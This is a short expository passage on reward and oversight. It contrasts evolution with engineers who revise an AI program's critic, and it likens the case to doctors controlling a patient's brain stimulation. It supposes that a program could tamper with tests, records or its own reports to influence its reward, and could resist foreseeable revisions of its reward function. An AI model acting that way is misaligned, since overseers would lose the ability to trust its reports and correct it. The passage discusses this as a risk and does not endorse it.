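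Natural selection has one advantage over the engineer because it acts on how many descendants an animal leaves, which the animal cannot increase just by falsifying a signal in its own head. An engineer has to rely on tests, records and perhaps the program's own reports. If the program can influence those, it can influence how the engineer revises its critic, and so indirectly influence its own reward. A program that evaluates future outcomes by its current reward function may also resist a revision it can foresee.

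An outside keeper can also disagree with the organism about what the critic should reward. The doctors who refused to turn up a patient's brain stimulation protected him from the kind of compulsion seen in the woman who could adjust her own stimulation, but they also decided for him how happy he should be.
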